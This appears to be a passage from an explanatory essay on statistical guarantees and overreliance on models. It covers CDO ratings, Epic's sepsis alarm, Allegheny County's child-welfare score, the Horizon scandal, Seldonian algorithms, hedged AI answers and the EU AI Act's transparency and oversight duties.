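where L is the share of the pool that defaults, p is each loan's probability of default, ρ is the correlation, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of the curve below it. In 2006 the Standard & Poor's program assumed that a mortgage security rated BBB, near the bottom of what counts as investment grade, had a 0.488% chance of defaulting within three years. For the top rating, AAA, the figure was 0.008%. Suppose a bank pools a large number of BBB securities, and investors recover nothing from those that default. The formula then gives the largest top tranche that would meet the AAA standard:

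| Assumed correlation | Share of the BBB pool that could be rated AAA |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 4% |

Real CDOs were more complicated, but an interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made this kind of CDO unprofitable to build. In about 2006, some specialists at one of the rating agencies estimated the correlation out of curiosity, by applying Vasicek's model to the underlying mortgages, and got about 0.8. They never wrote it up because rating these CDOs was not their job at the time and they knew their method was crude.

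The correlation was so high because the mortgage securities had already used up most of the benefit of diversification. Each one pooled thousands of loans, usually from many regions, and its rating already reflected this. The remaining risk was mainly that house prices would fall nationwide, and pooling the securities again could do little to reduce it. But at each agency, one group rated the mortgage securities, and another took those ratings as given and counted the benefit of diversification again. When a CDO was made from tranches of corporate CDOs, a single group handled both stages and traced the risk back to the original companies. Those deals offered fewer easy profits, and their market stayed much smaller.

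The default probabilities were wrong as well. By July 2009, 56% of the BBB subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. Vasicek's formula, with the probabilities the program assumed, gives the chance of so many defaults as about 1 in 2.7 million at a correlation of 0.3 and 1 in 660 at 0.8. A realistic correlation would have prevented most of the AAA ratings but would not have led anyone to expect the crash. The agencies had estimated mortgage risk from years when house prices rose almost continuously.

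### Whether anyone believed the model

In the popular account, bankers trusted a formula they didn't understand. Salmon (2009) wrote in *Recipe for Disaster* that Li's formula was making people so much money that its users largely ignored warnings about its limitations, and that it would "go down in history as instrumental" in causing the losses.

MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, looked for people who believed in the Gaussian copula and had trouble finding them. They drew on 114 interviews, including 29 with "quants", the specialists who build financial models. Eight of the quant interviews took place before the crisis began in 2007, so hindsight about the crash can't have influenced them. In five of those eight, the quant gave an opinion of the copula, and four of the opinions were negative, including those of two people who had made important contributions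 to it. The fifth quant, the most junior, praised its convenience but acknowledged that it tends to underestimate extreme events.

Their main complaint, which was easy to check, was that no single correlation ever reproduced the market prices of all of a pool's tranches, although the model has only one correlation for each pool. Traders had to enter a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones. One quant said that people called the model "not a model but an elaborate interpolation", and agreed with them.

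Bank staff kept using the standard model because their organisations made it costly to stop. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted the bank to count the expected profit immediately, to increase that year's bonus. Accountants allowed this only if the trader could give a credible value for the contract and show that other trades protected it against losses. They judged both by the standard model, because every other bank used it. A trader with a better model would have had to hedge in a way that looked wrong to everyone else, and might have shown losses for years before being proved right. J.P. Morgan's quants developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it internally only a year later, because everyone else had.

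These specialists relied on the model without trusting it. A warning about its assumptions would have told them nothing new.

This account may be incomplete. Eight early interviews are a small sample, and a quant may prefer to look cynical rather than gullible. After downgrades of Ford and General Motors in 2005 led to large losses for some hedge funds, a banker told the *Financial Times* that people had thought the models "almost infallible". One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees rejected that explanation, arguing that no trader was stupid enough to believe a position was safe just because the model balanced one risk. *Credit Rating Crisis 2009*, which is closer to the popular view, presents anecdotal evidence that overreliance on statistical models was a main cause of the failure of the ratings, because the models did not account for defaults that cluster when the whole economy weakens.

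People other than the quantitative analysts ("quants") did the most damage by relying on models. The quants' departments lost money, but not enough to bring down a global bank. The ruinous losses came from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) made up of mortgage securities. Other departments usually handled these CDOs, which one quant described as "less quanted or not quanted at all". Citigroup alone wrote down $34.1 billion on them. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund put total losses on these CDOs at $290 billion, the largest category in its estimate of losses from the crisis.

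The buyers relied on the ratings, and many knew little about the model behind them. MacKenzie quotes an interviewee who said that AAA tranches were easy to sell "to people who don't want to think". MacKenzie also asked a senior figure at a firm that managed these CDOs which correlation model the firm had used, and got a blank stare because the firm had no model of its own. The buyers therefore overtrusted the ratings and the agencies that gave them, rather than the model itself.

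Some of the reliance was compulsory. More than 100 US federal laws and 50 regulations referred to credit ratings, and in one survey 74% of American fund managers could not buy anything rated below a set minimum. Banks could also hold less capital against highly rated securities. A fund manager with doubts about AAA mortgage securities still had reason to buy them because they paid more interest than other investments with the same rating.

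Reliance on ratings also displaced investors who had been checking the loans. Buyers of BBB mortgage securities used to examine records of the individual mortgages, sometimes for as long as a week, and could refuse to buy until the seller replaced the bad ones. In 2005 and 2006, CDOs bought about 90% of newly issued BBB tranches. The CDOs' creators were sometimes unhappy with the quality, but they earned fees only if they completed the deal, which required little more than the right ratings. Two interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still produce large AAA tranches. High yields usually indicate high risk, so this amounted to searching for securities whose risk the agencies' models missed.

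Some issuers probably also shopped for ratings. *Credit Rating Crisis 2009* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, though more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The assurance was a test result reported by Epic, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83.

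The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

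That figure doesn't show how the alarm would perform on a ward, which also depends on the score that triggers it and on how common sepsis is. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, cites two other results from the same study. The alarm went off in 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of its alarms were right (its positive predictive value). Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so 1,000 stays would include about 70 cases. The alarm would catch 23 and miss 47, and it would also go off for about 170 patients who did not develop sepsis.

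Epic disputed the study, and its own figure may have been correct under its definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. The target was again the wrong one, since a hospital that read "0.83" would naturally have taken it to refer to the condition its doctors treat. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, a problem similar to using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure, as the earlier model did.

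*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the sepsis model's first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have predicted where in that range its own result would fall from a single figure supplied by the developer. It could have found out by testing the model on its own patients, but hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so.

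It is less clear whether Epic's accuracy figure led hospitals to rely on the model. The model came with a records system they already used, which may have mattered more than any claim about accuracy. The 2021 study measured the model's performance, not how doctors responded to it, so it doesn't show that anyone withheld treatment because the alarm was silent. Staff may instead ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

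In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, and this time the claim held up well. The table shows the results when each site set its alarm to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

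| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers the alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarmed patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better at every site than the first, whose AUC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital still couldn't copy another's settings. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's trigger score of 37. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a larger share of its alarms were false than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

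The last row of the table reflects a limit on the model's scope. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already had sepsis by then and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 42% of the total. A hospital that acted on the early scores would be using a validated product outside its stated scope, though the study does not report that any hospital did. A manager who read only "60% sensitivity" would overestimate the share of sepsis cases the model catches, even if everyone followed Epic's instructions.

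The study by Wong and colleagues would overstate the model's accuracy if alarms prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. The researchers also did not measure whether fewer patients died.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. By then, the poor results had been public for four years. Lack of information therefore can't be the only reason a hospital keeps a weak model. Habit or the work of switching may explain more.

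### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Since 2016, staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 for reported families. The score estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home. The worker decides whether the county should investigate, but the default for the highest scores is to investigate, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval. The assurance about the score came from tests on past cases and from the county's authority.

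For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong information into the model, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been and, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), compared how workers had responded to correct and incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

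This pattern could also appear if workers paid no attention to the score. Suppose their own judgement matched the score on 80% of calls when the score was correct and 55% when it was incorrect, because correct scores and good judgement both reflect the family's situation. The workers would appear to be catching the model's errors even if they never looked at the score. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so the workers were evidently giving the score some weight but not following it automatically.

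The result comes from real decisions and is good evidence that people don't always defer to an official score. In the clinical experiments, by contrast, even experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline workers had information the model lacked. They had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's records themselves. A low score would look odd to someone who had just heard about a serious injury.

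The study can't show that the workers' decisions were right for the children, because even a corrected score only predicts what the authorities will do, which is not quite the same as the danger to the child. But the fault could have done more damage if the county had let the model decide alone. No theorem or accuracy figure would have revealed it, because the error was in the data that reached the model after testing.

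### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was an accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, that the UK Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. It was not machine learning, but it is relevant because the assurance was a legal rule, which severely affected the people who had to dispute it.

When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases involving Horizon evidence. Some went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the system could produce false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

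Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission criticised it as impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was in working order, so a defendant had to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that the computer was reliable.

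That may be reasonable for a dispute about a speed camera or a clock, but subpostmasters had to raise a doubt about the software when they could see only the figures on the screen. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs and knew about other branches with similar problems.

Courts that apply the presumption also confuse general reliability with reliability in the case before them. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, and the software creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time but still creates 12 false shortfalls a year. If there are also 48 real thefts, a fifth of the shortfalls investigators see are false. Prosecutors only pursue branches with shortfalls, so errors are far more common among prosecutions than among accounts in general. A learnability theorem's bound on average error would mislead a court in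 the same way.

The presumption does not fully explain the wrongful convictions. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of the cases itself, although it was also claiming the missing money. The Court of Appeal found that it had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. With full disclosure, many defendants could have met the burden. The presumption made the failure more harmful because a court that heard no evidence of bugs was entitled to assume there were none. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was then still in force.

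### Whether a learnability guarantee caused any of the harm

None of these cases shows a learnability or convergence guarantee causing harm. The only theorem involved in any of them is Sklar's theorem, which concerns how separate probability distributions combine into a joint distribution, not whether a model will do well on new cases. Nothing in the interviews suggests that people bought or sold CDOs because of the theorem.

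The history of credit ratings suggests that a guarantee can do harm even if nobody is impressed by it. Funds had to hold highly rated securities and accountants accepted the standard model, so even people who doubted the ratings and the model used them, and the buyers who had read the mortgage records lost their influence. If a regulator accepted a learnability guarantee in place of a test on a hospital's own patients, the hospital would have less reason to run that test, whatever its doctors thought of the theorem.

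## Guarantees meant to protect users without expertise

The cases for and against guarantees both start from the fact that many people who use machine learning for important decisions are experts in their own field but not in statistics. Critics fear that a proof will mislead these people. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), argue that the right kind of proof can do work for them that they can't do themselves.

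The researchers want to change how responsibility is usually divided between the designers of learning programs and their users. A standard program looks for the model with the best score on some measure, such as accuracy, and a user who wants to prevent a particular harm has to build that requirement into the search. One way is to subtract a penalty for the harm from the score, but the user must then choose the size of the penalty. Another is to exclude harmful models in advance, but nobody can tell which of the countless possible settings of a neural network would hurt someone. UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers' plain-language account, says that when a system misbehaves, people should ask how its designers could have let the user prevent it, rather than what the user did wrong.

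Thomas and colleagues want the user to state only what must not happen and how much risk of it is acceptable. The designer then has to supply an algorithm that satisfies

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from it, g is the user's measure of harm (above zero when the model breaks the limit), and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

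The formula resembles the definition of PAC learning, but its guarantee is more useful to a doctor because it concerns a limit the user chose, in units the user understands, rather than a comparison with the best available model.

### From candidate to refusal

Suppose a hospital wants an alarm that misses at most 20% of the patients over 80 who get worse, and accepts a 5% chance of failure. The procedure runs as follows:

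1. The user enters the limit and the acceptable chance of failure.
2. The program splits the hospital's records into two parts.
3. Using only the first part, it selects a candidate, a model that predicts well and seems likely to pass the coming test.
4. It runs the candidate on the second part and calculates an upper limit on the true miss rate, with 95% confidence.
5. If that upper limit is 20% or less, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

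Suppose the second part contains 500 patients over 80 who got worse, and the candidate missed 75 of them, or 15%. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 5.5 percentage points, which makes the upper limit 20.5%, so the program refuses. With 1,000 such patients and the same 15%, the upper limit is 18.9% and the program returns the model. A refusal can mean that the hospital has too few records, even if the model is good. It can also mean that the user asked for something impossible, such as several definitions of fairness that no model can satisfy together.

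The proof works because the program chooses the candidate before using the second part of the data. If the candidate's true miss rate is above 20%, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on the held-back patients.

Some versions use Student's t-test instead of Hoeffding's inequality. The t-test gives an upper limit of 17.6% for the 500 patients, so the program would return the model it rejected before. The test assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is nearly true for a sample this large. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on such reasonable but false assumptions "quasi-Seldonian", but a buyer would see "95%" with either test.

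One test of the Seldonian method used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, a difference UMass puts at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference within a set limit of 0.05 points and always returned a model. In a second test, users could type in a definition of unfairness, such as a gap of more than 10 percentage points between men and women in how often the model wrongly predicts a low grade. The Seldonian method enforced all five definitions tried, while two existing methods designed for fairness each failed on at least one.

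The example closest to medicine is an insulin calculator for people with type 1 diabetes, which the researchers tested on a simulated metabolism. The user only has to recognize dangerously low blood sugar in past records and doesn't need to know which settings cause it. In 200 trials, the Seldonian method never made low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard method often made it more common, even though its score penalized low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues present the work as proof of principle and say that neither method is ready for direct use in patients.

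### Limits on what happens afterwards

A model can predict well and still do harm through the decisions based on it. A bank that replaces its lending model can see what happened to customers under the old model, but not what would have happened to them under the new one. *Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) extends the Seldonian approach to the consequences of such decisions with a method called THEIA.

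THEIA reuses the old records by reweighting them. If the old model approved a customer with probability 0.5, the outcome of that approval gets a weight of 1.6 when the new model would approve the customer with probability 0.8, and 0.2 when it would do so with probability 0.1. The weighted outcomes give an unbiased estimate of the new model's consequences, so the program can run the same kind of test on held-back data. The method needs an old model that made some decisions partly at random, with known probabilities. Weighting cannot show how loans would have affected a kind of customer the bank never lent to.

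Weber and colleagues predicted whether young people leaving foster care in the United States would find full-time work. They required that the consequences for each of two racial groups be no worse than under the existing model. A second experiment used 250,000 loan applicants and compared age groups. Across 500 trials, every model that THEIA returned met both requirements, while each competing method broke at least one in most or all trials. With little data, THEIA's accuracy in the foster-care test was about 90%, slightly below the others, but it matched them as the data grew. THEIA needed about an eighth of the available data to return a model 90% of the time.

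The experiments used data about real people, but Weber and colleagues generated the consequences with formulas so that they could vary how much a prediction affected someone's life. The results show that the method can respect a limit when consequences follow rules like these, but they provide little evidence about whether a bank could measure the right consequence. The guarantee also allows a 10% chance of failure for each requirement separately, so the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 20%.

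Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, try to protect model builders who never see the original data. Many builders start from a representation, a set of numbers that somebody else's model has produced from the raw records. The aim is a representation from which nobody can build an unfair model, carelessly or on purpose. A model is unfair here if its rate of positive predictions differs between groups by more than a chosen limit.

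To test a representation, the program trains an adversary, a second model that tries to work out each person's group from the representation alone. The representation passes if held-back data show, with enough confidence, that even the adversary's predictions differ between groups by less than the limit. On three datasets, with 20 training runs for each setting, the method kept within the limit at least 90% of the time, as guaranteed. Six other methods either broke the limit more often or predicted less well.

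The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the program trains one that falls short of this, so a stronger attacker might recover information that it missed. Luo and colleagues also assume that the test data and later data come from the same source. They point out that the guarantee still holds if the outcomes that builders want to predict change, because it does not involve those outcomes. But they leave changes in people's characteristics, or in the make-up of the groups, to future work. A bank in another city that used the representation might have customers who differ in these ways.

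### What the user still has to get right

These methods partly address the worry about unskilled builders. A beginner who overfits a model, meaning that it has memorized its training records, will probably get a refusal instead of a false sense of success. This improves on software that always returns something.

But the protection covers only harms that somebody thought to specify, as Thomas and colleagues say. If a hospital limits missed patients but forgets to limit false alarms, its alarm could go off for nearly everyone. The person who sets the limit may also be a seller with no reason to be strict. A product that may miss 40% of patients can carry the same "safety guaranteed" label as one that may miss 5%, much as two systems with very different values of ε can both count as differentially private.

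As with a learnability guarantee, the data must also resemble the data at the place of use, and no patient's records may appear in both parts. The program can't detect a violation of either condition unless someone adds a check for it.

After "No Solution Found", users are naturally tempted to change a setting and try again, and a non-specialist may not recognize the problem with doing so. If 20 bad candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Luo and colleagues stop after one failed test for this reason. Software could enforce the same rule by locking the held-back data, but a determined user could start again with a fresh copy.

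Even a user who does everything right can misread the 5%, which is the chance that a run of the procedure ends with a bad model. A run that returns no model counts as a success. Suppose 100 hospitals run the procedure on a hard problem and 90 of their candidate models break the limit. The test could let through four or five of these. If it also passes eight of the ten good candidates, about a third of the models in use are bad, even though the guarantee has held. This is a worst case, since cautious tests such as Hoeffding's let through fewer bad models than the guarantee allows.

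These experiments all ran algorithms on data, and none observed a nurse or a loan officer choosing a limit or deciding what to do after a refusal. UMass describes the design of easier interfaces as an important new research area, so the claimed shift of the burden to the designer is still partly a plan.

### Keeping the claim as narrow as the evidence

Other researchers try to keep people from reading too much into a guarantee by changing what accompanies it. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, proposes "behavior certificates", which pair evidence with a conclusion about the model's behavior. The evidence can be a proof or a test, and users judge the model from a collection of certificates of both kinds. Shen suggests grading each certificate from 1 to 5 on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether it is relevant to the intended use, and whether people can understand it. A proof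 might score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 on the other criteria, while a test on held-out data might score 4 on all three. These grades are illustrations, but they fit the earlier finding that a fresh test is often more useful to a buyer than a learnability bound.

In Shen's example of a bad certificate, a medical model did well on data from hospital A, and its builders concluded that it would do well at hospital B. The evidence was sound, but the conclusion went beyond what it supported. Shen advises writing each certificate twice, in technical language for developers and in plain language for everyone else.

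*Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* tested what happens when software ignores the scope of its evidence. Its framework gives one of three answers to a claim: "admit", "refute" or "open", meaning the evidence doesn't settle it. When the researchers removed the scope check and made 20 requests about future data, the software gave 19 answers that its evidence could not support, though some might have been right by luck.

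A guarantee's scope should specify when it stops applying as well as what it covers. Some guarantees should lapse after a particular event, as the certificates for groups of AI agents do when someone upgrades a model. A fixed expiry date helps with slower changes that nobody notices, though any date is partly arbitrary.

Monitoring can show that a guarantee has failed before it expires, but it takes time. Suppose the true miss rate of the hospital's alarm doubles from 15% to 30%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the hospital needs to see about 231 more patients over 80 get worse before it can be 99% confident that the rate is above 20%. That would take about two months at a hospital with 110 such patients a month, but nearly a year at one with 20, where the alarm would have missed about 70 patients by then. Watching for changes in the patients themselves is faster but, like the tests for distribution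 shift, can miss a change in outcomes. Checking more often also makes false warnings more likely. If each monthly check has a 1% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one in a year could be up to 12%.

### Listing the premises separately

A certificate usually gives only δ, the risk that the data were unrepresentative by chance. *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* limits the total risk of a wrong answer to δ plus the probability that a premise is false. If δ is 5% and there is a 30% chance that next year's patients will differ in some important way, the total risk could be as high as 35%. The probability of a false premise is often unknown, and a seller who advertises "95% guaranteed" leaves it out.

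The same work uses a forged document to show why the two parts need separate checks. The document put a quantity between 0.1 and 0.2, when it was actually 0.5. The automatic checker accepted the conclusion that the quantity was below 0.3, because that follows from the false range. Somebody had to find out where the numbers came from, since checking the reasoning more carefully would not have exposed the error.

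A system that records which premise each piece of evidence depends on can also respond sensibly when a premise fails. One experiment used 100 records from a NASA simulator that estimates how long equipment will keep running. It tested the claim that the average remaining life, as a fraction of a fixed maximum, was at most 0.5. The system had 68 direct values and had converted the other 32 from an older way of reporting. The average of all 100 was about 0.6, so the system refuted the claim. When the researchers withdrew the conversion rule, the 68 direct values still counted, but the average could now be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.73, so the answer changed to "open". Collecting 32 new values settled the question again, without the need to collect the other 68 again.

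A hospital that learned one laboratory's blood tests had been unreliable, for example, could use this approach to identify which results to replace and which to keep. However, such a system often declines to answer. Across 852 decisions in four datasets, it gave a definite answer in 405, all consistent with the records. These tests assess what the evidence supports, but not whether doctors will read the listed premises, and the practitioner's treatment of safety reports as "terms and conditions" suggests that many won't.

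### Hedged wording

The evidence about wording is better. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and most also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. For two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but".

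| Group | Final answer matched the system's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people significantly less likely to agree with the system and more likely to be right. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. A guarantee's certificate is normally impersonal, so a warning such as "this result may not apply" is closer to the impersonal hedges.

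The benefit of hedging also depends on how often the system is wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, hedging at random would improve overall accuracy only if the system was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a standard disclaimer on every answer could do more harm than good. The estimates are rough, and people who saw some hedges did no worse on the system's right answers than people who saw none. But Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket rules on expressing uncertainty until there is more research.

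### Silence, and asking the user first

A system that hedges still shows people its wrong answers, whereas one that abstains can withhold them. The same experiment suggests how much this could help. On the questions the system got wrong, people who saw its unhedged answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI answers. On the questions it got right, the figures were 88.5% and 77.9%. If the system had abstained on exactly the four questions it got wrong, and people had then done as well on those questions as the group without AI, their overall accuracy would have been about 77%, higher than in any of the groups. But no real system can detect exactly when it is wrong, and abstention helps only if the person can do the task alone, which is doubtful for a prediction about next week. Conformal prediction offers a middle course by giving longer lists of possible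 answers when the model is unsure.

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Some earlier studies found that this reduced overreliance or improved decisions, and veterinary radiologists who gave their own reading first were less likely to agree with an AI system. But Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Not All Trust is the Same*. In their study, 298 people predicted which of 15 university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated system that was right about 11 of them. Those who had to answer first were significantly more likely to accept the system's wrong advice.

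Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case became more open to the system's suggestion. The finding rests on only four wrong recommendations, and participants had nothing at stake. Radiologists may also defend a first reading more firmly than members of the public defend a guess about a stranger's grades. Still, a hospital that adopted this workflow as a safeguard could make overreliance worse without noticing. A staff survey would be a poor way to detect this, because participants' stated trust in the system correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often they followed it.

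### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these remedies into legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to supply clear, complete and correct instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe risks from foreseeable misuse and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act doesn't mention learnability theorems, but merely stating that a model is "provably accurate" would probably fall well short of these requirements.

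Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness is a modest goal, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. A company could meet the wording of Article 14 with a warning that changes nobody's behaviour, although the ability to override or stop the system might still help.

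Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products, which would normally include a hospital alarm that counts as a medical device. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Those standards could still specify how a provider should word a statistical guarantee.

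### One guarantee, written twice

The hospital's alarm could arrive with this notice:

> This alarm is mathematically guaranteed to be accurate to within 5%.

A seller could defend that sentence even for the earlier rule that was wrong about 35% of patients. A better notice, with invented figures that match the test on 1,000 patients over 80, might read:

> From January to September 2026, 1,000 patients over 80 got worse on our wards, and the alarm missed 150 of them. For patients like these, we expect it to miss no more than 19 in every 100. Limits calculated this way are too low at most one time in 20. About three in four alarms were false. The limit is an average, so it doesn't tell you whether the alarm is right about a particular patient. It doesn't cover younger patients or other hospitals. Our data team confirmed that data from these 1,000 patients wasn't used to build the alarm. We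 can't confirm that next year's patients will be similar, so we count the misses every month. The limit expires on 30 September 2027, or earlier if we change the alarm's software or the blood tests it uses. A patient who looks ill needs attention even if the alarm is silent.

The second notice also depends on Hoeffding's inequality, but it does not use the word "guaranteed". It separates the assumption somebody has checked from the one nobody can check yet. It also includes the false alarms, which a limit on missed patients alone would leave out. A busy doctor may read only the first two sentences, so the figures come first. The last sentence might be worth printing on the alarm itself. No study has compared notices like these, so nobody knows whether the longer one would change what doctors do when the alarm is wrong.
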